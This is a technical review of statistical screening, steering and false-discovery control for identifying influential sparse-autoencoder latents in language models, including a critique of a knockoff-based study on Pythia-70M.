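The most direct comparison comes from Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*. They use the model's own output as the response, specifically the log-probability that it gives to the answer. They then compare what recorded activations predict about an intervention with what the model's gradient predicts. If h stands for the activations, F(h) for the output and Δ(h) for the change that the intervention makes, the gradient's prediction is

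α = E[Δ(h) · ∇F(h)]

This is the intervention's first-order effect, which is accurate for small changes. One backward pass through the network gives the gradient for each prompt.

Guo and colleagues prove that recorded activations and outputs don't determine α in general. Two functions can give the same output at every recorded activation but have different slopes in a direction in which the recorded activations never vary. Every correlation, rank test or probe then gives the same result for both, but pushing the activations in that direction has different effects. Their simplest example is the copied-input problem with internal activations in place of inputs. A regression on the copy has a slope of 1, but changing only the copy has no effect on the output.

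They then tested 11 tasks on four language models. For latents that a feature-importance score had selected from recorded data, the first-order effect of steering was typically 3% to 5% of what a regression on the latent implied. When they set single latents to zero, the gradient correctly predicted the direction of the output's change in 91% to 97% of cases, depending on the model, and the regression did so in 17% to 35%.

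The second range is below the 50% that guessing would give, partly because the regression reads a latent only at the last token of the prompt. It therefore predicts no effect for a latent active only on earlier tokens, and Guo and colleagues count a prediction of zero as wrong. Regressions that average over all positions avoid most of this problem but still overstate the effects.

In 28 comparisons among latents that had already passed the feature-importance screen, the gradient ranked the latent with the largest steering effect first 16 times, the feature-importance score three times and the regression once. Guo and colleagues used each method to choose up to 10 latents per task. For every task and model, the sets chosen by the gradient had larger effects on new prompts than those chosen by correlation, rank tests or regression. The gradient did better than the feature-importance score on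 three of the four models.

One example, picked afterwards as an illustration, shows how much the rankings can differ. Gemma-2 9B gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the continuation of "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Removing the latent that the feature-importance score ranked first barely changed this probability, while removing the one ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403.

### A useful filter or the wrong ranking?

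These results support two readings. Dependence may be a reasonable way to shorten the list of latents, with errors that don't matter much as long as an intervention follows. Or it may rank latents by the information they carry, which is a different property from their effect on the output.

Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of response. A latent that responds to "primary" in the input depends on a property of the text, so there was never a strong reason to expect it to control what the model writes. But Guo and colleagues used the output as the response and still found large errors, because many latents can be proxies that follow the output closely while only a few affect it.

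There is also evidence that dependence scores work as a filter. CorrSteer's choices did far better than random ones, and Guo and colleagues themselves consider such scores useful for finding candidates. Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) use this two-step design in *Look Before You Steer* to find latents that control refusals. They keep the 300 latents whose activity differs most between harmful and neutral prompts, then discard those with too little measured effect on the output. Between 75 and all 300 remained, depending on the model and layer.

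The evidence therefore favours using dependence scores to choose candidate latents rather than to rank them. An analyst should keep many more latents than the final set needs, because the most useful ones may rank low. Even then, screening can miss latents that affect the output only in combination with others.

A correlation screen may not save much time when the output is the probability of a single token, because multiplying the gradient by the decoder directions gives the first-order effect of every latent in a layer at once, and the latents can then be ranked by estimated effect. The screen is more attractive when the output is a judgement about a long generated text, such as whether it is a refusal, because the gradient of that judgement is hard to compute.

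### Steering success and normal operation

All these comparisons treat the effect of an intervention as the right answer. But steering, like masking an image, can push a network outside its normal range, where a latent may have effects that it never has on real text. Steering can also miss a latent that the network needs. If the output is the smaller of z and 1, where z is a latent always between 2 and 3, increasing z does nothing, but setting it to zero reduces the output from 1 to 0.

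The direction of steering also matters. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes a small test model in which the correct latent pointed in the opposite direction from the feature it matched. Steering the latent in the wrong direction had a measured effect of exactly zero because a ReLU at the output removed the change.

Steering one latent can also affect others, because decoder directions overlap. If two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.4, pushing one latent by 10 also moves the activations by about 4 along the other's direction. Khan and colleagues measured how hard they had to push each latent to raise refusals by 10 percentage points. Latents with close neighbours usually needed a smaller push, with a rank correlation of −0.55 in the clearest case. Some of the effect credited to one latent may therefore come from its neighbours. On Llama-3.1 8B, all 300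 candidates reached the 10-point threshold when pushed hard enough, so reaching it is weak evidence that the model uses a latent when it refuses without steering.

Finally, a benchmark score measures whether the output improved, not whether the network relies on a latent. A network may rely heavily on a latent that leads it to wrong answers. Amplifying that latent would lower accuracy, so CorrSteer-P would discard it even though it helps drive the output.

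## How do learned representations break the independence assumptions?

Screening theorems assume that only a few features matter, that each active feature shows some dependence on the response, and that the rows of data are drawn independently. The stronger versions also assume partial orthogonality, meaning the inactive features are independent of the active ones. Units inside a trained network differ from ordinary measurements because training has shaped them. When a layer stores many concepts in few neurons, those neurons become dependent on one another, and a sparse autoencoder can split or merge concepts whenever that lowers its training loss.

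### Three concepts in two neurons

Superposition makes even a very small network violate partial orthogonality. Let f1, f2 and f3 be independent concepts, each equal to 1 when present and 0 otherwise, and suppose a layer has only two neurons. If the concepts' directions are 120 degrees apart, the neurons' values before any ReLU are

h1 = f1 − f2/2 − f3/2

h2 = (√3/2)·(f2 − f3)

With v2 and v3 for the variances of f2 and f3, the covariance of the neurons is

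cov(h1, h2) = (√3/4)·(v3 − v2)

If the concepts are equally frequent, this is zero, so the neurons are uncorrelated. They are still dependent. When exactly one of f2 and f3 is present, h2 is nonzero and h1 is 1/2 or −1/2. Otherwise h2 is zero and h1 is −1, 0 or 1.

Suppose the rest of the network uses only the first neuron, so that the output is h1. The second neuron is then inactive, and its population correlation with the output is exactly 0. Distance correlation and HSIC are more general measures, but they do worse here than plain correlation because they detect the dependence between the second neuron and the output and give that neuron a positive population score.

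Unequal feature frequencies add correlation between the neurons. If f1 and f2 are each present 10% of the time and f3 only 1%, the correlation is −0.37. SIS would then also give the second neuron a clearly nonzero score, although the output does not depend on it.

No arrangement of three directions in two dimensions avoids overlap. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a general lower limit of d(d − m)/m on the sum of squared overlaps between d directions of length 1 in m dimensions. For d = 3 and m = 2 this is 1.5, which the 120-degree arrangement achieves. For 65,536 directions in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B, the limit allows the typical cosine similarity between two directions to be as low as 0.02. Any one overlap can be tiny, but each direction can overlap with 65,535 others.

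Neurons can also be dependent without superposition. Shi and colleagues point out that if two perpendicular concept directions are rotated away from the neuron axes, neurons respond to both concepts. For example, if h1 = (f1 + f2)/√2 and h2 = (f1 − f2)/√2, then h2 is nonzero only when h1 equals 1/√2.

Real concepts are rarely independent. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, trained small autoencoders to compress Wikipedia passages, each represented by which of 10,000 common words it contained. Words that often appear together received similar directions. The twelve months formed a circle, with "Christmas" close to December. Some spillover between overlapping directions improves the reconstruction, because a passage that contains "December" is more likely to contain "Christmas". Clusters of related words were clearest when the autoencoder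 compressed each passage to only 200 numbers. They weakened at 800 but returned when training included weight decay, a penalty on large weights that is common in language-model training. Overlaps between directions should therefore follow the correlations between concepts, which gives an active unit many close proxies.

The lasso needs a similar assumption, that inactive features are not too correlated with active ones. Chaudhry, Yano and Monod (2026) write in *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* that dictionaries with more directions than dimensions necessarily violate it in language models. This is too strong in general, because in the three-concept example the condition holds when only one concept is present. It fails when f1 and f2 are both present, because their directions add up to minus the direction of f3, so a lasso can explain both concepts with one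 negative coefficient on f3. (A sparse autoencoder can't make this particular mistake, because its latents can't be negative.) The condition gets harder to satisfy as more concepts are present at once.

### One concept in many latents

Sparse autoencoders separate many of the concepts that neurons mix, but they often split one concept across several latents. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Martin-Linares and Ling, 2026) gives the example of a punctuation latent that splits into latents for commas, full stops and question marks, with none left for punctuation in general.

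Splitting weakens the marginal signal that sure screening requires. Suppose a concept is present with probability q, and m latents divide its occurrences equally, with exactly one of them on each time. A single latent is on with probability q/m, and only when the concept is present. Its covariance with the concept is therefore (q/m)(1 − q), and dividing by the two standard deviations gives

correlation = √((1 − q)/(m − q))

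For a concept present on 10% of tokens, the results are:

| Latents sharing the concept | Correlation of each with the concept | Times each is on in 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 500 |
| 5 | 0.43 | 200 |
| 10 | 0.30 | 100 |
| 100 | 0.09 | 10 |

A single proxy with a correlation of 0.4 would outrank all ten latents in the fourth row, although together the latents identify the concept perfectly. Distance correlation would not help, because for two on-off variables it equals the absolute value of the Pearson correlation. Summing the ten latents would restore a correlation of 1, but the analyst would first have to know which ten to sum. Splitting also raises the number of active latents from one to ten, so the shortlist must have room for all ten.

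The same dilution affects scores based on a network's weights. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) scores each latent's decoder direction separately and shows that when a concept is split across several latents, each receives only a fraction of the score that a single latent would. It suggests this is one reason a smaller share of latents pass its tests in Llama-3.1-8B, whose autoencoder has 32,768 latents, than in Gemma-2-9B, whose autoencoder has 16,384.

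The number of latents along a direction is a poor measure of that direction's importance. Shi and colleagues describe an ordinary sparse autoencoder that used 593 latents for one direction because activations varied greatly along it. Changing the activations in that direction had no effect on the network's behaviour after the first token. An autoencoder trained to preserve the network's output used only two latents for it.

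Absorption is a partial form of splitting. A general latent stops firing on certain examples because a more specific latent covers them. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) gives the example of a latent for words that start with S, which might not fire on "short". The specific latent's decoder direction then includes both "starts with S" and "short", so one latent fires instead of two and the sparsity penalty falls. If specific latents absorb a third of the occurrences of a concept that is present 10% of the time, the general latent's correlation with the concept drops from 1 to 0.80. Absorption also reverses the relationship between the two latents, which never fire together even though every "short" starts with S.

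Better training can reduce both splitting and absorption. In *C²R*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) add a penalty when latents with similar directions fire together, and report less of both problems without worse reconstruction. Matryoshka autoencoders, which train small dictionaries nested inside larger ones, preserve general concepts better, but Martin-Linares and Ling still find that some latents are redundant and some change between training runs. An analyst who retrains the autoencoder may therefore screen a different list of candidates.

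### Several concepts in one latent

Latents can also blend concepts. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, trained autoencoders with a single latent on activations made from two perpendicular concept directions, f1 and f2. Only the relationship between the concepts changed:

| Relationship | f2 present when f1 is present | f2 present when f1 is absent | What the latent learned |
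|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 20% | 20% | f1 |
| f2 occurs only with f1 | 20% | 0% | f1 plus about a quarter as much f2 |
| Positive correlation | 20% | 10% | f1 plus some f2, unless the sparsity penalty was strong |
| Negative correlation | 10% | 20% | f1 minus some f2 |

The second row shows why this happens. If the latent fires exactly when f1 is present, the reconstruction with the smallest squared error is f1 plus 0.2 times f2, because f2 is present in 20% of those cases. Chanin and colleagues call this hedging. Widening the autoencoder reduces hedging but worsens absorption.

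One test for hedging in Gemma-2-2b added 64 new latents to trained autoencoders and continued training. If an old latent had contained part of a concept that now had its own latent, the old latent's direction should move along the new one's. The old latents did move this way, by more than the same measurement gave for random directions. The effect shrank as the autoencoders' width rose from 128 to 65,536 latents, but it never reached zero.

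A limit on how many latents may be active at once can cause the same blending. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built a model with five concepts, with two present on average. The first concept was positively correlated with the other four. When the autoencoder could use two latents on average, it learned all five concepts correctly. When the limit was 1.8, the latents for the other four concepts each picked up part of the first, even though training had started from the correct solution.

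In a larger model with 50 concepts, 11 were present on average. With a limit of five active latents, the correct dictionary had a reconstruction error of 4.88, compared with 2.73 for the blended dictionary learned in training. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also prove that when the limit is too low, the correct dictionary is not a local minimum of the expected error. Lower reconstruction error is therefore not evidence that an autoencoder has separated the concepts.

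On Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b, small groups of latents predicted labelled concepts best when about 200 latents were active per token. Many public autoencoders use fewer than 100. Good prediction doesn't prove that the latents match the network's own concepts, so 200 is a rough guide. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose using the average similarity between decoder directions to find the right number, but in one of the models this measure was nearly flat over a wide range.

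Blending matters for a screen because it can create many proxies at once. Suppose 100 latents each track a different concept, but every latent's activation also includes 0.3 times the same additional concept. If all 101 concepts are independent with equal variance and the response is the additional concept, each latent has a correlation of 0.29 with the response.

### Cues that accompany reasoning

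Some behaviours come with a simple cue. For example, a model's written reasoning often contains words such as "wait" or "let", so a latent that responds to one of those words will depend on whether the text contains reasoning. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, give a reason why sparse autoencoders may favour such latents.

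They model an activation as a·v1 + b·g. The cue always lies along the single direction v1, while the rest of the reasoning, g, varies at random over k − 1 other directions, with an expected squared length of 1. The sparse code minimises the squared reconstruction error plus λ times the sum of the absolute coefficients. When the directions are perpendicular, this shrinks every coefficient by λ/2 and sets any that are smaller than λ/2 to zero. The theorem bounds the expected squared length of what remains of the varied part:

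b² · 2φ(u)/u, where u = λ√(k − 1)/(2b)

Here φ is the standard normal density, so the bound falls exponentially as k grows. With a = b = 1 and λ = 0.4, the cue's coefficient drops from 1 to 0.8, which keeps 64% of its squared length. An exact calculation shows the varied part keeps about 15% of its squared length if it is spread over 25 directions, 1.2% over 100, and less than 0.001% over 400. The two parts start equally large, but the penalty removes more from many small coefficients than from one large one. Ma and colleagues treat this argument as motivation for their experiments, since it leaves out how autoencoders learn their directions.

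The experiments compared latent activations on written reasoning and ordinary web text, ranked the latents by Cohen's d (the difference between the two average activations divided by the pooled standard deviation), and kept the top 100. If the two groups are the same size, the correlation with the label is d/√(d² + 4), so this is essentially SIS with a yes-or-no response, restricted to positive correlations. On three of the six models, the average d of the selected latents ranged from 0.68 to 1.04, which corresponds to correlations of roughly 0.32 to 0.46.

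They then inserted a few of each latent's most activating words or short phrases into ordinary text. Across 22 combinations of model, layer and reasoning data, this significantly raised the activation of 45% to 90% of the selected latents. This share includes small effects, and it is higher because each latent is judged by its strongest response to several ways of inserting the words. On the same three models, 23% to 66% of the latents showed a large effect, a shift of at least 0.8 standard deviations.

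A language model, Gemini 3 Pro, examined 248 latents that had not responded to the inserted words. For each latent, it wrote non-reasoning text meant to activate it and reworded real reasoning to try to keep it inactive. It classified none of the 248 as a genuine reasoning latent. This was a demanding test, since the model had up to ten rounds to find counterexamples, and perhaps few single latents for any broad concept would pass. Ma and colleagues note that reasoning could be spread across many latents. Their results are much stronger evidence against treating a high-ranking latent as "the reasoning latent" than against autoencoders containing information about reasoning.

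Latents can also depend on a concept when their directions are random or close to random. Shi and colleagues describe a control experiment with autoencoders of this kind, in which the best single latent for a concept scored 0.69 at predicting it, compared with 0.72 in a fully trained autoencoder. A random dictionary did much worse in another test, which measured whether editing a few latents changed the model's behaviour in a specific way.

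### Redundancy and the size of the active set

Screening theory works best when few features are active. A large active set weakens each feature's marginal signal. For example, if a network's output were the sum of 10,000 independent and equally important units, each unit's correlation with the output would be only 0.01. Nearly every neuron may also count as active if "active" means that the output depends on it, because trained weights are almost never exactly zero, so an analyst has to decide how large an effect must be to count.

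Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, searched Llama-3.1-8B for small groups of neurons that explain its predictions. A group qualified if removing it changed the prediction substantially, but keeping it and removing nearly all other neurons in the same layers changed the prediction little. Groups of at most 128 neurons explained the contribution of at least one layer on 10.3% of new prompts, compared with 3% for a random baseline. The search could have missed groups, so the true share may be higher, but these results don't support assuming that every prediction has a small active set.

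One of Shilov and colleagues' groups contains six neurons that, after "an", favour words starting with a vowel. The researchers measured the change in the model's predictions by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is 0 if nothing changes. The median divergence was 4.99 when they removed all six neurons, and 0.053 when they kept only those six and four others that are active on most text. But the six can replace one another. With the other neurons in those layers already removed, the average divergence was 0.06 with all six in place and between 0.06 and 0.07 with any one of them removed.

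Removing one neuron at a time would therefore miss all six, and a test of conditional dependence could miss them too. A marginal screen could do better, since neurons that carry the same useful signal can all score highly. But not every group is redundant. In one that copies names from earlier in the text, removing one neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

Models also differ in whether removing a single attention head is enough to change an answer. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) studies models that answer questions about images and sometimes rely on prior knowledge instead of the picture. In Qwen-VL 7B, removing 21 heads together changed many answers, but for 85.5% of those answers, removing any one of the heads alone was not enough. In PaliGemma 3B the figure was 35.3%, and one head accounted for 60% of the group's effect. Removing a single head usually left the answer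 unchanged but still lowered its lead over the alternative, so a continuous response such as this lead can reveal effects that a record of changed answers would miss.

Another way to deal with redundancy is to remove a direction instead of a unit. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) reports that, in a small language model with explicit logical operations, disabling the unit that distinguishes grammatical words from content words barely changed predictions. Removing the corresponding direction from the layer's whole output, and so from every unit's contribution, did 148 times as much damage as removing a random direction.

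Some backups have little effect until the main units are gone. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) looks for them by removing a set S of main units and computing, for every other unit u,

(effect of removing u after removing S) − (effect of removing u with S in place)

A positive score means that u matters more once S is missing. If u is also inactive in normal use, a screen can't detect it from recorded activations. But not every unit that compensates is a dedicated backup. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) points out that deleting a component tests only one size of change, so it can't distinguish a unit that switches on after damage from one that always responds in proportion to its input.

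Sometimes no backup appears. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) removed the connections that four models use to tell living things from objects, then searched again with the same method. It found no strong compact replacement in any of the four, although the search could have missed a more diffuse one.

### Tokens from the same document

The sure screening theorem for distance correlation assumes independent samples. Analysts who record activations often treat every token as a sample, but tokens from one document share a topic, an author and a style.

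Correlation between tokens from the same document can greatly reduce the information in a sample. Suppose an analyst records 500 tokens from each of 100 documents, and the products of latent and response that are averaged to estimate the covariance have a correlation of 0.1 within a document. The variance of their average is then 1 + 499 × 0.1, or about 51, times as large as it would be for independent tokens, so the 50,000 tokens give an estimate only about as precise as 980 independent ones would. Among 16,000 unrelated latents, the largest chance correlation would rise from about 0.02 to about 0.13.

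*Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager and colleagues, 2025) found that, in two language models, combinations of the preceding 500 tokens' activations explained up to 80% of the variance in a token's activations. For comparison, 500 random directions in a space of 2,304 dimensions would explain 22%. The paper also found that activations become more complex as a text goes on, so tokens at different positions don't follow the same distribution. If a latent and the output both tend to rise with position, they will be correlated even if nothing else connects them.

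The problem is worse for some latents than for others. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026) measured how long activations stay elevated along a latent's direction after the latent fires. The signal faded more slowly in real documents than in texts assembled from sentences of different documents, and the rate varied widely between latents. When a separate decay rate was learned for each latent, most decayed quickly and a few carried information over long stretches. If the response also changes slowly, such as whether a text is about law, these slow latents are the most likely to match it by chance. A screen that treats tokens as independent would therefore tend to rank them too high.

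The training objective of standard sparse autoencoders also wrongly treats tokens as independent. *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) instead assumes that tokens from the same sequence have similar high-level latents. The simplest remedy for the screen itself is to use one token, or one summary value, per document. 100 documents then give only 100 samples, but an analyst with access to the model can usually run it on more text.

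### Nearly orthogonal features

Overlap between directions depends partly on how people train autoencoders and networks. In *Superposition Without Interference?*, Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026) reduced it by penalizing the squared overlaps between decoder directions. They trained an autoencoder with this penalty, inserted it halfway through Gemma 2 2B, and adjusted the rest of the model to work with it.

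To test whether they could change one concept alone, they took 30 maths problems about men and swapped the latent for the man's name with the latent for another name. Using 12 names gave 3,960 cases. The new name appeared in the answer 74.9% of the time with the strongest penalty and 62.2% without it, while accuracy on the maths stayed about the same. But the name doesn't affect the solution, so the test shows little about changing concepts that the reasoning depends on. Other measures improved only slightly. The share of the original text that remained after the swap was 77.3% with the strongest penalty and 76.3% with none, and weaker penalties gave lower figures than no penalty.

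Miller and colleagues prove a bound on the unwanted effect of changing one latent by δ. The bound grows with δ² times that latent's total squared overlap with all the others. With 65,536 latents in 2,304 dimensions, this total averages at least 27 per latent, even if the directions are spread as evenly as possible. Isolated changes are still possible because only 20 latents are active at a time, so most of the overlaps are with inactive latents and have no effect.

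Without the penalty, the directions showed no tendency to become orthogonal, so the experiment is encouraging for networks trained with it but provides little evidence about existing ones. Orthogonal directions also don't make latents statistically independent. If "Paris" and "France" had orthogonal directions, a researcher could change one without disturbing the other, but the two could still appear together in so many texts that a screen of recorded activations couldn't reliably distinguish them.

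## Can the false discoveries of a screen be controlled?

Sure screening limits how many active features a screen misses, but not how many irrelevant ones it keeps. Statisticians usually measure that error with the false discovery rate (FDR):

false discovery proportion = (inactive features selected) / max(1, features selected)

FDR = average false discovery proportion over repeated samples

With a fixed cut-off, the FDR is unknown because the number of active features is unknown. With 200 samples, the usual n/log n rule keeps 37 features. At least 33 of them (89%) are false discoveries if four features are active, but as few as 7 (19%) could be if 30 are active. Deng and Zhang object that the rule depends only on the sample size. With 10,000 samples, it would keep 1,085 features even if only four were active.

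### Thresholds from p-values

If analysts know how a score varies for features unrelated to the response, they can choose a threshold that such features rarely pass. *A model-free Screening procedure* does this with the slope of a straight line fitted to each feature, divided by its standard error. It controls the false positive rate, the share of uncorrelated features that pass, rather than the FDR. One simulation had 2,000 features, 14 of them correlated with the response, and a target false positive rate of 10%. With 2,500 samples, the screen kept 213 features on average, and about 93% of them were false discoveries.

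A much lower target for the false positive rate reduces false discoveries if the screen actually achieves it. On data from 192 mouse cells, the same paper set the target at 0.00005 and selected 918 of 6,966 genes. At that rate, fewer than one would be expected by chance. But the paper's bound on the error in this rate is of order log n/√n, which is 0.38 for 192 cells, so the theorem can't guarantee a rate that small.

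The Benjamini–Hochberg method targets the FDR directly. Suppose an analyst tests 5,000 features and keeps those with p-values below 0.001. Chance should produce at most 5 of these on average, so if 50 pass, the estimated FDR is 10%. The method uses the largest cut-off that keeps the estimated FDR within the target. Its guarantee holds only under conditions on how the tests depend on one another, which are hard to check. The Benjamini–Yekutieli version allows any dependence, but for p features it multiplies the estimated number of chance selections by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/p, which is about 9 when p is 5,000.

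Deng and Zhang apply the Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure to their sliced form of Chatterjee's correlation. They prove that the procedure controls the FDR in large samples if p·log p, divided by the number of active features, grows more slowly than the cube root of the number of slices. This condition restricts p much more than the one for sure screening does.

All these methods test each feature's marginal relationship with the response, so they don't remove proxies. In the earlier example with two active features and 40 proxies, a good marginal test would select all 42 once the sample was large enough. If "active" means relevant given the other features, 95% of those selections are false, however low the target is set.

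### Knockoffs

Knockoffs deal with proxies by giving each feature its own control. A knockoff is an artificial copy of a feature, and the full set of copies must meet two conditions:

- **Exchangeability:** swapping any feature with its copy leaves the joint distribution of all the features and copies unchanged.
- **No extra information:** given the original features, the copies are independent of the response. This holds automatically if the analyst generates them without using the response.

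For normal features with variance 1, exchangeability means a copy has the same covariance with every other feature as the original does. The analyst can choose only the copy's covariance with its own original, 1 − h, and only within limits. A larger h makes the two easier to tell apart, and *FANOK* (2020) notes that copies should not be "too similar" to the originals.

In the proxy example, Y = X1 + αX2, and the proxy P and its copy each have a covariance of ρ with both X1 and X2. P and its copy therefore have the same covariance with Y, ρ(1 + α). X1 has a covariance of 1 with Y, but its copy has only 1 − h. Comparing each feature with its own copy therefore favours X1 and not P, even when P ranks first in an ordinary screen.

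The analyst computes the same importance score for each feature (Z) and its copy (Z̃), then takes the difference:

W_j = Z_j − Z̃_j

For an inactive feature, W is equally likely to be positive or negative, whatever its size. The number of features with W ≤ −t is therefore a slightly cautious estimate of how many inactive features have W ≥ t. The knockoff+ threshold for a target FDR of q is

T = smallest t > 0 for which (1 + #{W_j ≤ −t}) / #{W_j ≥ t} ≤ q

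The analyst selects every feature with W ≥ T. If 30 features have W ≥ 0.2 and two have W ≤ −0.2, the ratio at t = 0.2 is (1 + 2)/30, which meets a target of 0.1.

To see why this controls the FDR, let V₊ and V₋ be the numbers of inactive features with W ≥ T and W ≤ −T. The false discovery proportion is

[V₊ / (1 + V₋)] · [(1 + V₋) / features selected]

The choice of T keeps the second factor at or below q. With m inactive features and random signs, the first factor averages 1 − 1/2^m at a threshold of zero. A martingale argument shows that its average is still at most 1 when the data determine the threshold.

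At a target FDR of 0.1, the rule must select at least ten features or none. If only four features are active, at least 60% of any non-empty selection is false. The FDR can still be 0.1, but only if the procedure selects nothing in at least five runs out of six. Liu and colleagues prove that with s active features, the procedure can reliably find all of them if the target q is at least 1/s, but generally not if q is lower.

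The choice of score also matters. In the cancellation example, Y = X1 − 0.6·X2 and X2 is independent of Y. With h = 0.5, the copy of X2 has a correlation of 0.375 with Y, because it keeps X2's correlation with X1 but is only partly correlated with X2 itself. A marginal score therefore gives X2 a negative W. This is an exception to Liu and colleagues' statement that W is never negative in the population when the copies are exact. Coefficients from a regression on all the features and copies would give X2 a positive W.

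### Screening first, then knockoffs

The standard recipes for copies need more than 2p samples, so Liu and colleagues screen first. Their method, PC-Knockoff, splits the data into two parts:

1. On the first part, rank all the features by projection correlation, the angle-based measure of dependence, and keep the top d. The second part must have more than 2d samples.
2. On the second part, generate copies of those d features, compute each W from squared projection correlations, and apply the knockoff+ threshold.

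Splitting the data prevents a chance correlation that got a feature through step 1 from counting again in step 2.

The simulations had 1,000 samples and 5,000 features, 10 of them active. Step 1 used 250 samples and kept 100 features, so its FDR was 0.90. With a target FDR of 0.2, step 2 cut the list to about 13 features. Across five models, the final FDR was between 0.16 and 0.19, and the final list included all ten active features in 93.5% to 99.5% of runs. With a target of 0.1 and count data, it included all ten in 81.5% of runs. Four of the five models used normally distributed features, which are the easiest to copy.

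The guarantee assumes that step 1 kept every active feature. If step 1 dropped an active feature X1, a proxy for X1 could hold information about the response that no other surviving feature has. Step 2 could then select the proxy, and this would not be a false discovery under the null hypothesis that step 2 tests.

Cheng and colleagues avoid both copies and data splitting. Their Copula Divergence converts each variable to ranks, so all features without ties have the same score distribution when they are independent of the response. A single simulation by shuffling can therefore provide that distribution for all of them. In the threshold rule, they replace a feature's W with the share of shuffled scores below the feature's score, minus 1/2.

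They tested this on 400 samples with eight active features. The features were independent of one another, so there were no proxies. The table shows results for a target of 0.15 with the version of the score they recommend by default.

| Method | FDR, p = 1,000 | Runs that found each active feature | FDR, p = 2,000 | Runs that found each active feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues' rule | 0.16 | 76–81% | 0.16 | 65–70% |
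| Same score, Benjamini–Hochberg | 0.16 | 90–100% | 0.20 | 91–100% |
| PC-Knockoff | 0.21 | 82–88% | 0.29 | 88–94% |

The new rule stayed closest to the target but found fewer active features. At this target, it can select only zero features or at least seven. With 2,000 features, it found each of the eight active features at nearly the same rate, which suggests that it selected nothing in about 30% of runs. If so, the false discovery proportion averaged about 0.23 in the other runs.

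### When the copies are only approximate

Knockoffs require the joint distribution of the features, but no model of how the response depends on them. In *Asymptotic FDR Control with Model-X Knockoffs*, Fan, Gao and colleagues (2025) study the common shortcut of generating copies as if the features were normal, with the right means and covariances. If the features are not normal, the copies are not exchangeable with them and the finite-sample guarantee no longer holds. For some scores that use only means and covariances, they prove that the FDR still stays within the target in large samples, under further conditions. For other scores, they conjecture that the copies must match more of the distribution.

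The shortcut often works in practice. On HIV data with categorical features for mutations, Fan, Gao and colleagues found an FDR near the target of 0.2 in almost all cases. But it can fail badly. In *Knockoffs for the mass* (2018), where the features came from a mixture of normal distributions, copies generated from the mixture gave an FDR of 0.18, while those from a single normal distribution gave 0.56. *Robust inference with knockoffs* (2018) relates the loss of FDR control to how far the assumed distribution of each feature given the others is from the true one.

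Copies that match only means and covariances can lead to false discoveries. For example, let X1 be standard normal, let X2 be X1² plus noise, and let Y = X1². X2 adds no information about Y once X1 is known, so selecting it would be a false discovery. But X1 and X2 are uncorrelated, so such a copy of X2 can be pure noise. X2 then predicts Y much better than its copy does, and more data makes its selection more certain. An exact copy would follow X1² as closely as X2 does.

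### Knockoffs for sparse-autoencoder latents

Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, applied knockoffs to the latents of a sparse autoencoder for Pythia-70M, a small language model. Enkhbayar kept the 512 of 32,768 latents with the highest average activation on 4,096 sentences from movie reviews. The response was whether the review was positive or negative. Enkhbayar generated a Gaussian copy of each latent, fitted a logistic regression with a lasso penalty to the 1,024 latents and copies, and used the difference in absolute coefficients between each latent and its copy as W. With a target FDR of 0.1, the threshold for W was 0.158, and 129 latents passed.

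These numbers show how many latents had strongly negative scores. If N latents had W ≤ −0.158, the rule requires

(1 + N) / 129 ≤ 0.1

so N is at most 11. Barring ties, it must be exactly 11, because a smaller N would have let the threshold fall further. The estimated number of false discoveries is therefore 12 out of 129, or 9.3%.

That estimate depends on how well the copies match the latents' distribution. Enkhbayar claims control of the FDR "regardless of the underlying distribution or model architecture", but according to the abstract, the guarantee relies on the standard knockoff assumptions, with a Gaussian surrogate for that distribution. The surrogate is a poor match for latents that are often exactly zero and never negative. The latent with the third-highest W was active on only 5% of sentences, while its Gaussian copy would almost never be exactly zero, so counting zeros would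 be enough to tell them apart. The study doesn't include a test on simulated labels with known active latents, so the actual FDR could be well above 0.1.

The FDR is an average over repeated experiments and doesn't limit the errors in any one list. So even with exact copies, it would be wrong to report, as Enkhbayar suggests, that "at most 10% of our 129 discoveries are false positives". Enkhbayar used a single random seed, and different random copies could produce a different list.

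Correlated latents cause another problem. Splitting, blending and related concepts all make latents correlated, and Enkhbayar's recipe uses the same h for all 512:

h = min(2λ, 0.95)

Here λ is the smallest eigenvalue of the latents' covariance matrix, apart from a small stabilising term. Suppose all the latents have variance 1 and two of them have a correlation of 0.99. Then λ is at most 0.01 and h at most 0.02, so every copy has a correlation of at least 0.98 with its original, including the copies of latents unrelated to that pair. In a regression on one latent and its copy, a correlation of 0.98 makes the standard errors about five times as large as they would be with an uncorrelated copy. *Rejoinder* (2019) describes a simulation in which a nearly singular covariance matrix left Gaussian knockoffs with no power. Choosing a separate h for each latent would limit the loss of power. Enkhbayar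 doesn't report the value of h, so it is unclear how much power the study lost.

Low power matters because Enkhbayar concludes that the 75% of latents not selected "represent noise or spurious correlations". Controlling the FDR limits errors only among the selected latents. If two latents carry the same information about sentiment, neither adds anything once the other is known, so knockoffs could leave both out. Enkhbayar never tested the other 32,256 latents, and ranking by average activation disadvantages rarely active ones.

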